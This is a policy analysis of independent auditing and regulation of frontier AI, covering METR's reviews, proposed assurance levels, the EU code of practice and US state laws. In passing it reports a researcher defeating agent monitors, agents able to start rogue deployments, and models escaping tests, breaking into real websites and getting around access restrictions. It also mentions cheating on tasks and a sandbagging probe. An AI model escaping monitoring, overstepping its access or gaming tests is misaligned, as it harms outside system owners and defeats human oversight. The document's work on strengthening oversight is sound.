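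The arrangement also left METR free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

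Working inside a company can also reveal weaknesses that testing a model can't. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). But monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to succeed.

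### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, launched with a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 calls for evaluators to choose their own methods, receive payment that doesn't depend on results, and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A report should also identify the evaluator, the scope of the work and any limits on access or publication. Readers can then give a result less weight if, for example, the evaluator had four days and the company could veto the text.

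Disclosure doesn't guarantee access. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to specify what the auditor may examine, when the company may restrict access, and how disputes will be independently mediated. If a company withholds records without a good reason, they think the auditor should infer that the records are unfavorable, as financial auditors do. That would stop a company from improving its report by hiding the worst evidence. Auditors also need staff to feel free to talk in interviews. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute that one of them linked to communications with METR, and this may have made others more cautious.

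METR has already won better publication terms than those in OpenAI's excerpts. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose. But they had no right to approve the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and saw a draft only a week before publication.

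METR found that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. No company had an obvious commercial reason to publicise that conclusion.

However, the terms let any participant leave silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Requiring evaluators to name every company that starts an assessment would fix this, but might deter some companies from starting.

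Evaluators who test a model without an invitation need legal protection as well. A researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous material may break its terms of use, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith testers from account closures and lawsuits if they can show that they followed disclosed rules, reported problems responsibly and didn't take or misuse sensitive data. Developers can promise this protection without waiting for a new law, but a developer that objects to outside testing has little reason to do so.

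### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes its aim as making outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the evidence required at the levels below it.

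| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some documents and interviews | Undisclosed models, and gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | A partial view of model internals, training and testing logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more |
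| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon.

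If a company says its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, a level 1 auditor could report finding no such ability in three weeks of testing. A level 2 auditor could also repeat the company's own tests, check that it hadn't picked only the favourable results, and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Only an auditor at level 3 or higher would have a good chance of discovering that the company had secretly trained a second, more dangerous model. Level 4 is meant for cases where even a rival government must be able to trust the result, such as an agreement between the US and China.

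METR's stay at Anthropic resembles level 2 in its length, interviews and internal data. But it dealt mainly with how fast AI was accelerating research, so it couldn't support a level 2 conclusion about the company's safety as a whole.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

A fixed fee removes the most obvious way for a company to buy a good result. But the evaluator may still hope for another contract, and a company that can choose its evaluator can avoid the strictest one. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that these incentives matter a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely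 that a factory met a pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a similar pool for AI. Frontier companies would contribute to it, and the Frontier Model Forum would help start it. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. But the Forum's members are the companies that need testing, so the fund would be much more credible if somebody else chose the evaluators.

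METR has gone further by refusing payment for this work. It relies on donations from individuals and foundations, and also lists UK AISI among its supporters. But it still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that this affected its four-company assessment. METR gave companies the option to exit silently, partly to protect its relationships with them, and seldom objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions.

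Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since a company usually chooses and pays its auditor. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The planned industry standards authority may also take on certification. Brundage and colleagues also favour cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. The benchmark in other fields is typically 10% or 15%. An evaluator with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its income from each, so a specialist in frontier AI might have to find other work to meet the benchmark.

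Credit ratings show what can go wrong without effective oversight. The companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them. Because issuers could take their business to another agency, each agency had a reason to be generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

AI testing is harder than financial auditing or credit rating. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds, and accounting rules define what counts as an error. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI audits have no detailed, generally accepted criteria, and that a conclusion can become misleading within days as the developer changes its system. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Investors can compare credit ratings with later defaults, but there may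 be no similar track record for an evaluator's estimate of a rare disaster. A board that inspects evaluators would therefore have to judge their methods without much evidence of which ones work.

### What developers answer

Developers accept outside testing in principle. Frontier Model Forum (2025) sees it as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". Developers are mainly concerned about security, cost and the quality of the testers.

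The security worry is reasonable. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) says it already allowed only the researchers testing an unreleased model to see its outputs, and had everyone refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

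Developers can reduce the risk further by having auditors work on company premises or devices. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried secure hardware that lets a tester run an evaluation without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models. Until this works on frontier models, deeper access will require a good deal of trust in individual testers.

Even a $1 million fee is small for a leading developer, so staff time and delay probably matter more. Regular assessments of the whole company, like METR's four-company exercise, reduce the delay because at least some of the testing isn't tied to launch dates.

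OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a poorly designed test can understate or overstate a model's abilities. When UK AISI let models use 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) on a cyberattack test, up from 10 million, their performance rose by as much as 59%, so a tester with a small token budget could have missed a dangerous ability. METR, by contrast, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating.

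These examples are a reason to hold testers to high standards, but not to prefer a developer's own tests, which can go wrong in the same ways. Good testing also depends partly on the access a developer provides. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail on purpose by suggesting that a high score might block its release, but the model still answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test. Without that access, Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt the reassuring scores.

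OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on how to get the best performance from its models. That should prevent some underestimates of what the models can do, as long as evaluators remain free to use other methods too.

### When a test reaches real systems

In 2026, several models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in tests built by one evaluation partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, an outside cybersecurity tester. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of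 the simulation.

In UK AISI's incident that July, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. They had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not how the agents could use the open internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that two of the 19 events UK AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

At least three parties might be able to prevent such an accident. The tester sets the network's limits and writes the instructions. The developer trains the model and often agrees to turn off its safeguards. The host, which runs the computers for the test, may be able to block outgoing traffic. In many legal systems, a victim can sue anyone whose carelessness contributed to the harm, so more than one of the three could be sued. A contract between the developer and the tester can divide the cost between them, but it can't take away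 the right of a website owner who didn't sign it to sue.

The configuration mistake at Irregular makes the tester the obvious party to hold liable, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if their liability is out of proportion to their fees. They also warn against protecting auditors so broadly that nobody is liable.

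Suppose an evaluator with $2 million in assets and insurance earns $500,000 for a test that causes $20 million in damage. If the evaluator alone is liable, it goes bankrupt and the victims are still $18 million short. It seems better to let the victims claim from the developer, and let the developer recover up to $2 million from the evaluator if the evaluator was careless. The victims then get the full $20 million, and both companies have a reason to check the network. A host that doesn't know what its customer is running should share the cost only if it agreed to contain the test or ignored a warning.

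However, a developer that pays for testers' mistakes will want more control over the tests. After the incidents, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and sets rules for monitoring and stopping them. All of these can make testing safer, but a company could also use them to narrow a test it would rather avoid. Common rules written by someone other than the developer would make that harder.

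Disclosure was uneven. UK AISI detected its incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August because Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

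A sensible disclosure rule would require the tester to tell the affected system's owner as soon as the tester can identify them, because the owner may need to change passwords or repair damage. The tester should tell the developer at the same time, along with any other developers using the same test environment. Irregular reported related incidents involving other companies' models, so one mistake can affect several developers. Public disclosure can wait until the owner has closed the security hole, but probably not much longer.

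In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

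A permanent ban on internet access would make tests safer but less realistic, since many customers use models that go online. Close monitoring and a short list of permitted sites might be a better compromise.

The same month, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR researchers the same kind of access to internal systems as its employees, which raised questions about METR's independence. US regulators similarly base inspectors inside the largest banks and nuclear plants. Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff may become too sympathetic to them, but they can also look for evidence themselves, which makes it harder for the company to control what they see.

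### Whether there are enough evaluators

Evaluators cannot currently test every frontier release in depth. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025. METR produced six in partnership with developers and the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement. The full list goes back to 2023, and all the partnerships on it were with OpenAI or Anthropic.

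Four of the 2025 reports covered models that OpenAI released that year. If the five developers with CAISI agreements and Meta each made four major releases a year, evaluators would have 24 releases to test. METR's six partnerships would cover a quarter of them, mostly for one kind of danger. For GPT-5, OpenAI brought in outside testers for four areas: autonomy, scheming and deception, planning of laboratory work, and cyberattacks. Testing 24 releases in all four areas would take 96 evaluations a year.

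The cost would be manageable. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate for level 1, auditing 24 releases would cost roughly $7–14 million a year. Staffing needs also look modest. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so two such assessments a year at each of six companies would occupy about seven people full-time. Covering four areas in similar depth would take about 28 people, and including all 20 Seoul signatories would take more than 90. These staffing figures leave out test design, security and management, so the real need could be several times larger, though probably still in the hundreds.

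Finding suitable auditors may be harder than paying them. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, and Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading audits of those companies. They suggest training university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills. Training them will take time, and the White House accord of September 2026 has increased demand by giving companies until December to hire auditors.

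## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the EU, a regulator can force a developer to hand over a model, which an independent evaluator can't do. The AI Act, an EU law that entered into force in 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find. In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that describes in detail how a company can do this. Under the code, outsiders should normally test the model too. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that decline must still comply with the Act.

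### Which models the Act covers

All providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these models pose "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

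The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher.

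The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter doubt that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations will keep working. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to raise it or add other criteria, such as capability. Otherwise the regulator could spend much of its time on models that are far from the frontier.

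A company that signs the code can follow it to show compliance with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its measures with those in the code, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. The code therefore affects even companies that reject it, because the regulator will judge their measures against it.

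The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

### What a signatory does before a release

A company that has signed the code's safety and security chapter needs a safety framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current abilities of the company's model. For cyberattacks, a model might reach one tier when it can help a novice break into a poorly defended company network, and the next when it can break into a well-defended one by itself.

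The company then lists the risks its model could pose. It identifies some itself, but the code requires it to include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

Next, the company evaluates the model. Its testers must use state-of-the-art methods and bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities by failing on purpose. The company then combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

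Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If they aren't, it can't go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risks again. As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own limit and judges whether the model has crossed it.

Under the code, a signatory must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It submits a Model Report with all the relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples could show that a model "failed" a hacking test only because the test software kept crashing. Signatories have to give the public only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

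| What the AI Office receives | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Unredacted safety framework | Five business days after the company approves it |
| Model Report | By the day the model goes on the market |
| Updated report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| First report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days after the company learns that its model was involved |
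| First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |
| First report on a death | Ten days |

If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore may not read the evidence before people start using the model. The code requires companies to test a model before release but not to get the AI Office's approval.

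### The rule on outside testing

Besides running their own tests, signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" of systemic risks. These evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. The code's figure of 20 business days for most evaluations applies to both external and in-house evaluators.

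Evaluators must also be financially independent of the developer. The code doesn't say how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before it counts as dependent, so an evaluator with only two or three large clients can't be sure it qualifies.

This is a much firmer promise than the Paris Call's, which left developers to decide when outside testing was appropriate. But a company can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The first draft of the code also named the AI Office as a possible tester before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final rule doesn't mention the AI Office as a tester, although the Act separately lets it evaluate models.

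To see how the first exception works, suppose a company released model A in January after a full assessment with outside testers. In June it wants to release model B, which is cheaper to run. The company scores both models on quick benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 81 | 79 |
| Cyberattack skills | 64 | 60 |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 45 | 52 |

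Model B scores no higher than A on general ability or cyber skills, so the company could skip outside testing of B for cyberattacks if it also foresaw no materially different way for B to cause harm and knew of no other difference, such as weaker filters, that would materially increase the risk. But B scores seven points higher on biology, so the company would still need outside evaluators to test it for biological risks. If evidence later emerged that A was unsafe, the company would have six months to find another reference model or complete the tests it had skipped.

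This exception is reasonable for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested, and it frees scarce evaluators to work on new capabilities. A new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor and so won't qualify. However, companies can disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The code doesn't clearly stop a company from using one model as the reference for a slightly stronger one, and then using that model as the reference for a stronger one still, so small increases could add up over several releases. The company also runs the benchmarks itself, and a model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment.

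The second exception could matter more when evaluators are in short supply. A company can rely on it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, fails to find an evaluator. It must then treat the lack of outside tests as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The code doesn't set a minimum fee, so a company could offer too little to attract anyone. It would have to explain to the AI Office how it met the exception's conditions, which may discourage a search designed to fail.

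The code calls for outside testing to continue after release. Unless a model counts as "similarly safe" under the code, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, the version of it with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning if available. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms would give evaluators much more freedom to publish than the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, which require its prior written approval.

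### Who signed and who refused

The Commission currently lists 21 signatories. The best-known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of them don't make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little practical effect on them. In August 2025, Euronews counted 26 signatories (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). A few small companies are no longer listed, but all the large developers remain.

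Some signatories were more enthusiastic than others. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed but remained worried that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe, for example by delaying approvals or exposing trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which gives it the same commitments on model evaluations as OpenAI and Google. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far. The company must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and must show that it does so without relying on the code.

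Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't say which measures he meant, but the rule on outside testing gives the complaint some support. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, and its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The code normally expects both. By not signing, Meta can argue that good internal tests are enough, but the Act still requires it to test its models.

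No Chinese developer is on the list. Alibaba and DeepSeek were also missing from the Seoul commitments. The Act still applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market.

### Objections to the drafts

European companies objected mainly to the timing and complexity of the rules. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Mistral signed the code despite having asked for the delay, which suggests that it could accept the rules.

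Civil society groups thought the drafters had given too much ground to large developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that model providers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. The Commission says that independent experts led the drafting and many stakeholders took part. The chairs say they took feedback from providers, civil society and other experts over several rounds and had to make difficult trade-offs. These accounts describe the intended process but don't show that every group had equal influence.

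Some members of the European Parliament also objected that a draft from March 2025 made it optional for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider such risks when they draw up their own list, though they can conclude that a particular model doesn't pose them. They must always include the four compulsory risks.

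Organisations representing authors, performers and publishers criticised the final code for protecting copyright too weakly and called it a missed opportunity, but the Commission endorsed it. xAI had rejected the code's copyright chapter for demanding too much, so it's hard to see what wording could have satisfied both sides. Because the Commission divided the code into chapters, this dispute did not keep xAI from accepting the rules on testing.

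The US government objected to the code as a whole and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

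Restricting sales may be a stronger threat than a fine, but Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can say it has solved the problem or switched to another model. Recalls also don't work for open-weight models, so regulators must rely almost entirely on tests before release.

The AI Office is small for this job. It had 145 staff when its powers took effect, 38 of them in the AI safety team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in that team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts across the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget, but even if all of them went to AI safety, the team would have only 76 people.

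That may be one reason the office prefers to start with discussion. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks aren't enough. The talks began in the first year, before the Commission could compel anyone to answer.

The first formal step came in late August, when the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Soares reports that the requests dealt with security, access for independent testers and monitoring after release. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

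The AI Office soon questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents about the incidents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

Soares notes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an earlier incident, from May 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI had signed the code, which contains detailed reporting deadlines, but its signature didn't ensure that the regulator heard about the incident.

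On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

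Any investigation will have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's preamble also excludes models that a company uses before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024)). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act therefore "very clearly" doesn't cover the summer's incidents. In his view, a model that escapes from a test hasn't entered service in any ordinary sense (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

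The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed official who gave Euronews a narrower version, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened at Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform with customers in the EU.

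These two positions are compatible if the duty to manage risk begins during training but the Commission acts only when a failure affects people outside the company. Both sides can find some support in the text of the Act. Its exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But that phrase refers to planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory, and a test that the developer thought was a closed simulation is not an obvious example.

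The dispute matters less if the provider later releases the model. If a model escapes from a test in March and goes on the market in May, the provider must show that the model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can ask how the provider took the escape into account. If the provider never releases the model, the regulator has to rely on the broader reading.

A model may also fall under the Act without a public launch. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and then puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A developer whose own staff use such a model may therefore already have duties under the Act, although if they use it only in the US, the developer could argue that it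 hasn't put anything into service in the EU.

If the Commission wins this argument, developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their tests properly, but they may also become more reluctant to run dangerous tests or report accidents. The official's narrower position seems a sensible compromise because it exempts sealed tests and holds the developer responsible when a test harms somebody else. But a court may decide that the Act, as written, doesn't allow it.

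### What signing has changed

There is little public evidence that signing the code made any company test more. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the code, and that its talks with them are meant to improve their practices. It doesn't identify any test that a company added, lengthened or opened to outsiders as a result.

The timing of some changes is at most weak evidence that the code caused them. xAI published its overdue final safety framework within weeks of announcing that it would sign the safety chapter, but it had already promised one at Seoul and might have published it at that time even without the code. OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside evaluators well before the code existed.

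Meta refused to sign the code but still took part in METR's four-company assessment in early 2026, so a company can accept outside testing without signing. The code may still have influenced Meta's decision, because Meta has to satisfy the same law as the signatories and may have wanted evidence to show the regulator.

A better test would compare how many outside evaluators each company used before and after August 2025, how long they had and what access they got. The AI Office should already have much of this information for the signatories, since a Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or justify not using any. The Office could publish totals without revealing any company's secrets.

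## US state laws and bills in Congress

No US federal law requires AI developers to test their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mainly require companies to publish a testing plan and follow it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals that would go much further, but none had become law.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

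A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, how it tests for them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards.

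The law does not require a specific test or a passing score, and a company could probably satisfy the passage on outsiders by describing a very small role for them. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked only embarrassment if it ignored its framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company might prefer to keep its framework vague to avoid such disputes.

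When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, which gives the state some information about unreleased models.

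A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so delaying its sales by a day could cost it more than the maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

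*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's general approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. The evidence companies disclose can help officials write stricter rules later. So far, the law does much more to support trusting companies than checking their claims. The report accepts that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system, and it leaves officials with hard choices about how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first.

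### New York, Illinois and the missing audit

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes many of its definitions and duties from California's law, but Pozza, Scott and White point out some differences in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The most striking is the reporting deadline.

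| | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
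| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |

The new office can write rules, so New York could make its duties more specific without passing another law. The law firm Davis Polk says the office can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

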